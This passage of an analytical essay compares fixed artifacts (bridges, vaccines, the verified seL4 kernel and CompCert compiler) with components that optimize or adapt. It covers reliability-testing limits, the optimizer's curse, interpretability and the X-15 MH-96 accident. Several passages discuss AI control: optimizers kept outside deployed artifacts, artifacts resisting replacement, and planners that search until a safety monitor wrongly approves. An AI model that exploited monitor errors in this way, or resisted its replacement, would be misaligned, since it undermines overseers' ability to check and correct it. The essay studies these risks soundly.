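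The search also uses the vaccine as a stand-in for the virus, so how well its result works depends on how closely the two resemble each other. For measles the resemblance has lasted, apparently because the virus cannot change the parts that antibodies attack without losing its ability to infect cells. Manufacturers still use strains that descend from a virus isolated in 1954. (Measles vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which could in principle evolve in the body.) One dose is about 93% effective at preventing the disease and two doses are 97% effective, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota. At 97%, there are three cases among vaccinated people for every hundred among a similar number of unvaccinated people with the same exposure.

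Measles has nevertheless returned to the United States. Gounder (2026), in *Measles at Home, Retreat Abroad*, cites official figures of 2,242 confirmed cases in 2025, 93% of them in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. The unknown cases make the 93% figure a poor measure of the vaccine's effectiveness, but it suggests the main problem was too few vaccinations rather than an outdated vaccine strain.

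Influenza viruses change their surface proteins continually, and experts choose new vaccine strains for each season months before it begins. Maloney, Reeves and colleagues (2026), in *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*, compared American patients with respiratory illness who tested positive for influenza with those who tested negative. In such a study, if the odds of a positive test are, for example, 0.6 times as high for vaccinated patients as for unvaccinated ones, the estimated effectiveness is 1 − 0.6, or 40%. For people under 18, the vaccine was 38% to 41% effective against outpatient visits and 41% against hospitalization. For adults, it was 22% to 34% effective against outpatient visits. Slides by Budd report 30% effectiveness against adult hospitalization and describe the estimates as lower than in recent seasons.

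The circulating viruses had drifted away from the vaccine. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* found that 92.7% of 1,754 H3N2 viruses belonged to a group called subclade K. After vaccination, people's antibody levels against this group were 1.62 times lower than against the virus in the vaccine. Drift does not explain the whole difference from measles, however. Zhu, Quint and colleagues (2026), reporting on the same season in California, note that effectiveness also varies with patients' characteristics.

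### Software

A bridge that holds a heavy load will usually hold a lighter one, but a program that correctly handles a million records may crash on an empty file. Software also has no equivalent of the immune system, which produces the protection after a vaccine is given. Extra margin in one part of the code doesn't make up for an error in another. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs, so engineers need a proof to cover them all.

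The best-known proof of this type concerns seL4, a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an error in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the system at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each operation does, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them. The team then proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash, follow an invalid pointer or get stuck in an infinite loop, whatever instructions a hostile program sends it.

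Most of the work was proving invariants, statements that hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them. One of the simplest is that only the kernel's idle thread, which runs when there is nothing else to do, is ever in the idle state. An invariant is roughly like a bridge's design load, because it covers an unlimited number of situations without anyone listing them.

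The seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use and 11 into work specific to seL4. It filled 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need 8 person-years for the code and proof together, twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no guarantee. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification, which would cost $87 million and provide less assurance.

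Student projects and a port to another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the assumptions behind the kernel's proof. The proof leaves out about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works and stays within its operating conditions, and that other devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. The original proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors a further automatic check removes the need to trust it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the specification may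 not describe what users want, but answer that it is a third of the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

CompCert addresses the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Its central theorem has the form

for every behavior B that is not an error: if S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

where S is the source program, C is the compiled code and S ⇓ B means that running S produces the observable behavior B. In other words, if the source program runs without error, the compiled program behaves in the same way. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, put the effort at 42,000 lines and about 3 person-years, with 76% of the lines devoted to the proof. The compiled code ran on average 12% slower than code from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second level of optimization. By the time of Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, the totals had grown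 to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years.

Random testing supports the theorem. In early tests, researchers found that every other compiler they tried miscompiled some programs, while CompCert's errors came from parts the proof did not cover and from a gap in its description of the processor. CompCert's advantage in such tests later shrank. Regehr ran two batches of a million random programs through newer versions and found no errors in CompCert, but the first batch exposed only one in GCC, and the second exposed none in GCC or Clang, another ordinary compiler. Ordinary patching had made those compilers very reliable on this kind of program, though a million successful tests do not guarantee that the next program will compile correctly. Aviation authorities give some weight to CompCert's guarantee. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that developers of a computer for ATR 42/72 aircraft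 had, for the first time, earned certification credit for using the compiler.

### The optimizer outside the artifact

People have to maintain or update all of these products to keep them useful. Inspectors check bridges for cracks and corrosion, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Improving Bridge Safety and Reliability with LRFR* (2009) promotes a method for rating bridges already in service, as a companion to the design method. Experts reselect the strains for influenza vaccines. Even CompCert's developers released a version in February 2026 that fixed minor bugs.

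Software engineers have studied this dependence most closely. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) reports that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went to maintenance. *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1979) sets out five laws drawn from about eight large programs. The law of continuing change holds that a program that reflects some part of the real world must keep changing or become steadily less useful, until replacing it costs less than keeping it. Under the law of increasing complexity, each change tends to damage the program's structure unless someone works to repair it. The other three laws describe regularities in the process, such as a roughly constant rate of work.

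These regularities have not held up well. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen tested Lehman's laws, which by then numbered eight, on 705 releases of nine open-source projects. They confirmed only continuing growth and continuing change, the law that matters most here. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) likewise found that its open-source data mostly contradicted Lehman's law of smooth, self-regulating growth. Programs keep changing partly because they alter their own surroundings. Godfrey (2013) describes a feedback loop in which people start to use a program, their environment and needs change, and the program then has to change as well. Lehman wrote that "People do the work" in this process and that programs do not change spontaneously.

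A skeptic can use this record against the engineering reply by arguing that bridges, vaccines and programs appear to contain no optimizers only because we leave out the people who maintain and update them. Flint's example of builders who replace missing walls applies here, since a bridge and its maintenance crew, taken as one system, can replace a rusted bolt. The experts who choose influenza strains each year also closely resemble the real-time reasoner in Soares's argument.

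Whether this refutes the reply depends on how much the word "solution" covers. A frozen vaccine does part of the job of protecting people from influenza this winter, but no single vaccine will protect them for the next thirty. The solution to that longer problem is a series of vaccines together with the laboratories and committees that keep revising them, and it contains optimizers whether or not the organizations themselves count as such. The skeptic is therefore right that people don't solve lasting problems in a changing world without continued optimization. But the reply depends only on the narrower claim that people have mostly kept the optimizer out of the thing they deploy, which is consistent with their inspecting and patching it afterward.

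Artifacts also differ greatly in how much outside work they need. The measles vaccine strain has lasted for decades, while influenza vaccine strains may last a single season. A proof can remove some of the work, and Klein and colleagues point out that programmers no longer need to fix implementation bugs in verified code. Programmers still have to change the code when users want something new, and the proof makes this more work. A feature that changed less than 5% of seL4's code took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel.

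Leaving the optimization to people, outside the artifact, matters for safety mainly because the artifact then stays the same between revisions. Engineers analyze the same bridge that people drive over, and a laboratory can test a sample of vaccine knowing that the rest of the batch will not revise itself. People can also examine a proposed change and reject it before it takes effect. An outdated program may be expensive to replace, but it will not act to prevent its replacement.

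Both software projects use the same separation internally. seL4's designers let programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory, so they had to prove only that the allocation mechanism works, not that anyone's policy is sensible. CompCert has to assign the values in a program to a small number of fast storage slots, called registers, and two values in use at the same moment cannot share one. Finding a good assignment for a large program is a hard search problem. Leroy left the search to an unproved routine and instead proved a simple checker that goes through the conflicting pairs and stops the compilation if any pair shares a register. A bug in the search can then waste time or produce slow code, but it cannot silently produce a wrong assignment.

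This arrangement lets people use an optimizer they do not trust. Drexler hopes to get something close to this from proposals and independent critics. The arrangement works in CompCert because Leroy could write down exactly what makes an assignment correct, and because checking one is much easier than finding one. A strategy for curing cancer offers neither advantage, so people would have to judge a proposed strategy on incomplete evidence.

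An optimizer outside the artifact can also be too slow. Influenza viruses can drift between the choice of vaccine strains and the end of the season, as they did in 2025–26. A car in traffic must respond within a fraction of a second and cannot wait for its makers to issue a new version. Fixed artifacts suit problems that change more slowly than people can revise the artifacts, or that vary in ways designers can cover with a margin or an invariant.

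The safety benefit also depends on who does the revising. If an AI chose the strains or wrote the patches, the products would still be fixed, but their safety would depend on the AI and on whoever reviewed its work. Gwern's argument about speed applies to that review, because the longer human checks delay a patch, the more the software's owner gains by skipping the checks.

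## What it costs to test and understand a component that chooses its own actions

Engineers trust a frozen artifact partly because the thing they test is the thing people later use. This is less true of a component that chooses its own actions. Such a component can create at least three difficulties, which people often describe as one problem but which can occur separately. Learning can make the component opaque, because a training process sets millions of numbers and nobody can explain how they produce its behavior. Run-time search can make it unpredictable, because it works out its choices in circumstances its designers never examined. If the component changes after release, the engineers' test results apply to an earlier version.

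| Component | Opacity from learning | Unpredictability from run-time search | Change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked image classifier | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-written chess program | No | Yes | No |
| PID controller that retunes itself | No | No | Yes |
| AI agent that searches and keeps learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A locked model, a learned model whose parameters do not change after release, can be as repeatable as a bridge. A laboratory can test one copy of a locked classifier and know that every other copy will label the same image the same way. But a programmer can understand every line of a chess program and still not know what it will play on move 30.

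### How long a component must run without failing

One cost of testing applies to every component, fixed or not, and depends only on how rarely it is supposed to fail. Suppose that failures happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). Testers who want to claim, with confidence C, that the true rate is below λ need a test so long that a component with a rate of λ would pass it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives

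T = −ln(1 − C)/λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures at the claimed rate. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the claimed rate, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. It does not mean that a component that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

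Some aircraft equipment must have a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single unit. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses commercial aviation as its example and argues that the limited flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one unit would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing, and a test of 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

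Butler and Finelli also examined several shortcuts, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Rare shared failures are also nearly impossible to detect. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century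 of testing will most likely show no joint failure. Shared failures would also affect Drexler's arrangement of rival proposals and independent critics, since AI models with similar training may well make some of the same mistakes.

Faster testing helps if a component acts rarely. Assuming each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one receiving a single input per day needs 1.3 years. They warned that this helps little with real-time systems such as flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs per second. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers can now simulate very long tests. It then remains uncertain whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that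 checks the results does so correctly.

Road traffic is less demanding than aviation because people tolerate a much higher rate of fatal accidents. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a comparable claim about them would take only a few million miles.

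The size of the fleet matters a great deal here. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly" and pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. By the same arithmetic they would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a developer who puts 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show beforehand. (Robotaxi fleets have since driven distances of this order, so their crash records can now supply evidence that nobody had in 2016.)

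Kalra and Paddock contrast this with the testing of ordinary car parts. Engineers don't need millions of miles of driving to test a curtain air bag, because they can define the conditions in which it must work and recreate them in a laboratory. They can measure how quickly it inflates at different temperatures and crash a few cars with it installed.

### When the component changes

The formula assumes that λ stays the same during and after the test. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini says this assumption of an unchanging system in unchanging use is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful as a best-case check, since a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

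Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a changing failure rate makes testing harder because testers would have to estimate a whole curve instead of one number. To do that, they would have to put the system into a typical state for each moment of interest and test it separately at each one.

Suppose the 100-car fleet gets new driving software every month, and the developers can't carry over any evidence from the old version. The fleet drives about 1.8 million miles in a month, so even a month without a death would support only the claim that the cars cause fewer than about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. More months without a death wouldn't lower that limit, because each update restarts the count.

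Discarding all the old evidence is usually too harsh, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers how much of it assessors can keep, using the example of a car that drives in one city through different seasons. Evidence from autumn and winter may not represent spring and summer. But an assessor may have good reason to believe that the car is no more likely to fail in any given scenario under the new conditions than under the old. The paper combines this belief with the earlier record in a conservative calculation, which reduces the amount of new driving required, although the belief needs support from outside the driving record.

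When people write an update, they can often show that it is no worse than the previous version by examining what changed. This is much harder for a component that revises itself in use, because its owner would need grounds for believing that every future revision will be no worse than the one before, and nobody may check the component between revisions. Engineers can make this easier by limiting what may change. A PID controller that adjusts its three constants within tested ranges has changed far less than an agent that rewrites its own instructions.

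### When the component picks its own situations

A component that chooses its actions can also invalidate its test results without changing, because its choices partly determine how often it meets each situation. Its overall failure rate is an average over those situations, weighted by how often it meets them. For a bridge, traffic and weather determine those weights.

Imagine a delivery robot that fails once in a million trips on main roads and once in a thousand trips through narrow alleys. During testing, it uses alleys for 1% of its trips, so it fails about 11 times in a million. Then the city closes some main roads, and the robot's planner starts choosing alleys for half of all trips because they are now quicker. The robot now fails about 500 times in a million trips, roughly 45 times as often, although its software is the same and it handles every street as well as it did in testing.

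A component's choices also make its operating record harder to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. To find out, analysts must reconstruct what would have happened if the car had carried on, including how other drivers would have reacted. They need a model of traffic to do this, so part of the evidence about the monitor comes from a simulation. Statistical methods for this kind of assessment also usually assume that each decision is an independent sample from a stable mix of situations. Salako and Muhammad accept that this is at best approximately true, because one decision affects the circumstances of the next.

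Run-time search adds its own error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will on average get less than they expected, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. In their simplest example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

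The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best-looking of 10 is overrated by about 1.5σ, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2σ. In real problems the options differ in value, which reduces the overestimate because a better option can be chosen without a lucky error. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results for such cases, but the pattern remained.

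This does not make it a mistake to choose the highest estimate. If all the estimates are equally reliable, it is still the best choice available, and only the expectation is wrong. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the expectation with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand. In the simplest version, if the true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, then

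expected value = m + (estimate − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If the options vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half, so an option that appears to be 3 units above average is probably about 1.5 units above it.

The problem is more serious when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a planner compares twenty equally good plans, and its estimates have errors of 0.1 for the ten familiar plans and 1 for the ten novel ones. A novel plan will get the highest estimate more than 99 times in 100. In effect, the planner has searched for the plans its model is most wrong about. The Bayesian correction would prevent this if the planner knew how large its errors were, but people usually know least about the size of their errors when nobody has tried the plan.

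Design-time search suffers from the same curse. A baker who tries fifty recipes will overrate the winner by up to about 2.2σ. But the baker can bake the winning recipe again for new tasters, and their score will be unbiased because it played no part in the choice. Engineers do the same when they choose a design and then run fresh tests on it. A component that searches at run time makes a new choice at every step, often with no chance to test it before acting.

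A component that chooses its own actions may also run out of time. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) defined the reliability of such a system as the probability that it plans and carries out a response before a deadline. They pointed out that the nature of planning can make a program fail by this standard even after its programmers have removed every bug. A difficult situation may need more search than the deadline allows. The lookup tables that replace some predictive controllers avoid this problem because engineers can calculate the slowest lookup time in advance.

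The difficulty of testing and understanding a device that searches depends on the actions available to it. The difficulty is small for a furnace controller, because engineers can study its worst choice beforehand, and severe when the available actions are too varied for anyone to do that.

### What an explanation adds, and why learned components lack one

When engineers cannot test something for long enough to trust it, they usually rely on an account of how it works. Flint's essay *Search versus design* traces such accounts to the way people design things. Designers alternate between construction, which is putting parts together, and factorization, which is reorganizing the result into pieces they can describe simply and accurately. Flint calls such a description a "helpful story". For example, a programmer can use the database program Postgres by thinking in terms of rows and tables, without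 knowing where the data sits in memory. This works because the developers of Postgres set out to make that description true.

Flint uses "search" to mean construction without factorization. A search tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores well. Most possible programs are tangled, and the score doesn't favor the few that people could follow, so a search will usually return something tangled. Training a neural network is a search of this type, done at design time. The finished network may be fixed and do no searching itself, yet still come with no explanation of why it works.

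Flint's main example is a neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers, in a setting where one mistake would be fatal. The conditions for learning are ideal, because the trainer can generate unlimited examples and knows the correct answer to each. But even if the network passes every test, nobody knows what it does with longer lists or larger numbers than those tested. For a short sorting routine written by hand, a programmer can give an argument that it works on lists of any length. Flint says he would trust the network only after taking it apart and understanding each piece. He notes that American regulators also approve new aircraft partly on the basis of the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works.

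One reply is that designers' accounts can be false. The programmers of seL4 understood their kernel well, yet the proof still uncovered 144 defects in it. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody tracks how often a property that engineers have "proved" later turns out not to hold. Flint's definition requires a helpful story to be accurate, but engineers still have to find out whether a given story is. With an explanation, they at least know where to look, because they can check each part separately.

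Living things are a more direct counterexample, since evolution is a search and people can partly understand its products. An animal has bones that support it, muscles that pull on them and a tube that food passes through. Flint grants that trees and human bodies contain subsystems, and suggests that the limited information in a genome pushes evolution toward them. But he notes that biologists have studied trees for centuries and haven't finished. Knowing what an organ is for often doesn't help much with detailed predictions. A doctor who knows what the liver does must still rely on trials to learn whether a new drug will damage it.

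Developers can also search specifically for models that people can understand. Flint discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a limited set of data rarely singles out one best model. Many models will do almost equally well, and some are probably simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules. If she is right, opacity often results from using the most convenient training method, and developers could avoid it by putting more work into the search. Flint finds this persuasive but thinks Rudin asks for too much simplicity. A 3D printer is hard to understand at a glance but easy with a good manual, and he would like methods that produce complex models together with accurate manuals. Rudin's approach has also been less successful with images. Her networks for recognizing birds compare parts of a picture with similar parts of earlier pictures. People can inspect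 these comparisons, but the layers that extract the features being compared remain opaque.

### What researchers can prove or explain about neural networks

Formal verification would remove the need for long tests if it worked for learned components as it does for seL4. In 2017, researchers proved safety properties of an experimental drone collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 neurons each. By 2022, entrants in an annual verification competition were proving statements about an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

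Proofs about neural networks are limited by what engineers can specify as well as by the networks' size. Most proofs about image classifiers establish only that no sufficiently small change to one particular picture will alter its label, whereas the proof for seL4 covers everything a program might ask the kernel to do. The drone networks allowed broader proofs because they had only a few inputs, such as distance and speed, and engineers could state the right advice for whole ranges of those inputs. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a language model that gives advice or writes software, so a faster proof program would not be enough to verify one.

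In *Design for Validation*, NASA engineers Johnson and Butler argued that formal verification of ordinary systems is practical only if designers build the system to suit it, and that reliability calculations are practical only if few components interact and they do so in simple ways. Standard training methods don't optimize for ease of verification or for few, simple interactions.

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network works after it has been trained. Flint's essay describes how Chris Olah and colleagues, in early work on image classifiers, traced the way a network assembles a circle detector from curves and a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Flint admired the work but thought that decomposing entire networks was a long way off. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied related methods to one of the company's commercial language models. They found that when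 the model wrote rhyming verse, it represented possible rhyme words before starting the line. This bears on whether a language model compares options internally, which nobody can settle from its output alone.

The same researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these accounts captured only part of the computation. The method is a large advance on curves and circles, but it explains particular responses after the fact. An engineer who wants to rely on a model needs to know, as Flint did with the longer lists, how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried.

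### Checking each choice

Engineers can sometimes check each action a component chooses instead of verifying the component itself. Salako and Muhammad describe a self-driving system in which one channel proposes a maneuver, a monitor allows or rejects it, and a fallback channel takes over if necessary. CompCert similarly checks the output of a search that has not itself been proved correct. If the monitor caught every dangerous proposal, the proposing channel could be opaque, unpredictable and constantly changing without making the car dangerous.

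CompCert's checker can determine whether an assignment of registers is correct, but a monitor in traffic has to predict what will happen next and will sometimes be wrong. In Salako and Muhammad's hypothetical record, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. It intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangers. If the log showed only that there were four errors, an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had been too cautious four times or had missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such coarse records cautiously can still make a system look safer than it is.

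The problem is worse if the planner tries many maneuvers until the monitor allows one. This search will tend to find the monitor's mistakes, just as a search for high scores finds errors that happen to raise the score. The monitor's record also depends on the planner it was guarding. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that when the learned core of a self-driving car changes, so does the set of failures that its safety subsystem has to handle. A monitor that missed two dangers in 50,000 proposals from last year's planner may miss more in the same number from this year's, even if the new planner makes fewer mistakes overall.

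## Adaptive components in aircraft, medical devices and industrial safety systems

Long before anyone trained large neural networks, engineers had to decide how far to trust a component that changes itself. In the 1960s NASA and the US Air Force fitted one of their three X-15 rocket planes with a control system that adjusted its own sensitivity during flight. It worked well for years, then contributed to the program's only fatal accident.

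### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 bomber released each X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the X-15 could then climb above 350,000 feet. In thin air, its tail surfaces had to move much further to produce the same turn. Near the top of the climb they had almost no effect, so the pilot used small rockets called reaction controls.

The pilot of either of the first two X-15s could select the gain of the stabilizing system, meaning how many degrees a control surface moved for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, had a system called the MH-96 that chose its own gain as follows:

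1. It converted the position of the pilot's stick into a desired rate of rotation and subtracted the actual rate.
2. It multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces by the result.
3. A filter picked out any oscillation near the frequency at which the control loop starts to shake when its gain is too high.
4. If this oscillation was weaker than a preset level, the system raised the gain, and if it was stronger, the system lowered it.

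The gain was therefore supposed to stay just below the "critical" value at which the loop becomes unstable. This meant the designers did not have to measure the air around the plane or work out its aerodynamics precisely in advance. The MH-96 compared no alternative actions, so it fails Hubinger and colleagues' test for an optimizer. Its history provides evidence about components that change after release, but little about run-time search.

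NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights with the MH-96 adaptive control system. Only two lasting failures affected the system's performance. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight and better in thin air. One pilot called it "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a simulator, it could control versions of the aircraft that nobody could fly without it.

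But the gain was seldom near its critical value, because the filter could not isolate the oscillation it was meant to measure. Thompson and Welsh described two opposite errors in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some oscillation at the filter's frequency, so they could drive the gain too low. This mattered little in dense air, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. A large, slow command could cause the opposite error by pushing the electronics to their limits, which hid the small oscillation. The gain then rose past its critical value until the control surfaces were swinging as fast as they could move, and the swinging sustained itself. NASA recorded two flights on which this briefly left the pilot with no roll control.

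### The loss of the X-15-3

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for a flight to about 250,000 feet. According to the timeline Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc one minute after launch, and the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

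The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. On most flights this would have been harmless, but the MH-96 also used its average gain to switch the reaction controls on (above 90% of maximum) and off (below 60%). As a result, the reaction controls were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. No light or gauge showed Adams that they were off. Thompson and Welsh noted that they happened to come back on just before several of his planned maneuvers, so the aircraft seemed to respond normally.

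Around the peak of the flight, Adams switched to a separate stick that worked the rockets directly. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other one. His corrections turned the nose further from the direction of travel until, half a minute after ground controllers told him he was in "real good shape", the aircraft was flying sideways at 240,000 feet and entered a spin.

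The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive. By then all the gains had reached their maximum, because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation had hidden the oscillation that normally lowered them. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, its tail surfaces became more effective and the pitch gain should have dropped, but instead the loop became unstable. The surfaces swung back and forth through 20° at their top speed of 26° per second. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so Adams lost effective control of both. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

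The original accident board attributed the loss of control to the electrical disturbance, distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had degraded Adams's flying during the climb or the planned maneuvers. They put more weight on managers who had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and on ground controllers who saw signs of trouble but did not call off the mission. The researchers thought calling it off could very likely have saved the flight. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a companion paper by Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), also treats the electrical, control and instrument failures together.

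The MH-96 still contributed to the beginning and end of the accident. Its low gain had switched off the rockets that would have resisted the turn, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's final destruction to the oscillation the system produced. They add that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he changed sticks, as he was supposed to, but that his workload was extremely high. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the adaptive feature was not solely to blame but could not "be absolved", since in theory it was supposed to cope with such conditions. They advised designers to check that an adaptive system had distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one. Fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6.

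The accident is weak evidence of how risky adaptive flight control is. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the MH-96. If a fatal accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of it happening on a flight with the MH-96 would have been about one in three. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control, but few crewed vehicles have had such systems. Engineers can learn much more from the accident about how adaptation can fail. The MH-96 adjusted itself according to a signal that stood in for the quantity its designers cared about, and the signal became misleading in the conditions where the adjustment mattered most.

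### Stability proofs and the dynamics they leave out

No one had proved that the MH-96 was stable. By about 1980, control theorists had proved stability for a broad class of adaptive controllers, but only under certain assumptions. For one common type, *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists these as a known delay between action and effect, a known limit on the complexity of the machine's equations, and a known direction of response. Real machines also have unmodeled dynamics, such as small lags and flexible parts that engineers leave out of their equations.

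*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that, because of these omissions, the proofs could fail to hold for real machines. Commands that oscillated at particular frequencies, or small persistent disturbances, could drive a controller's gain up without limit until the machine became unstable. Earlier versions of the result had caused so much argument that the journal printed the paper with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

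A small example shows how this can happen. Let x be a machine's distance from its target, and suppose that without control x grows at a rate equal to itself. The controller pushes back with a force of g × x and adjusts its gain g by the rule

dg/dt = x²

This is a simple case of the adaptive law analyzed in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013). An error in either direction raises the gain, and nothing lowers it. In theory this is safe, because every gain above 1 makes the machine stable.

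Now add a steady wind of strength 1. The error settles at 1/(g − 1), which shrinks as the gain grows but never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising. Starting from a gain of 2, it follows

(g − 1)³ = 1 + 3t

where t is the time in seconds. Suppose also that the motor responds with a slight lag that the designers ignored. For a smooth lag with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second, Hussain and colleagues' stability conditions put the highest safe gain at 16.2. The controller reaches this after about 1,170 seconds, or nearly 20 minutes. Until then its performance improves steadily, as the error falls from 1 to less than 0.07. Engineers who tested it for 15 minutes would have seen nothing but improvement.

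Control theorists responded with many modifications, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) cites more than a dozen papers from 1979 to 1992. Some modifications stop the adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. Others cap the gain or add a leak that pulls it back toward a default value. Hussain and colleagues proved that a suitable cap keeps the whole system within finite bounds for a class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. They described most earlier responses to Rohrs as qualitative or as valid only near certain conditions.

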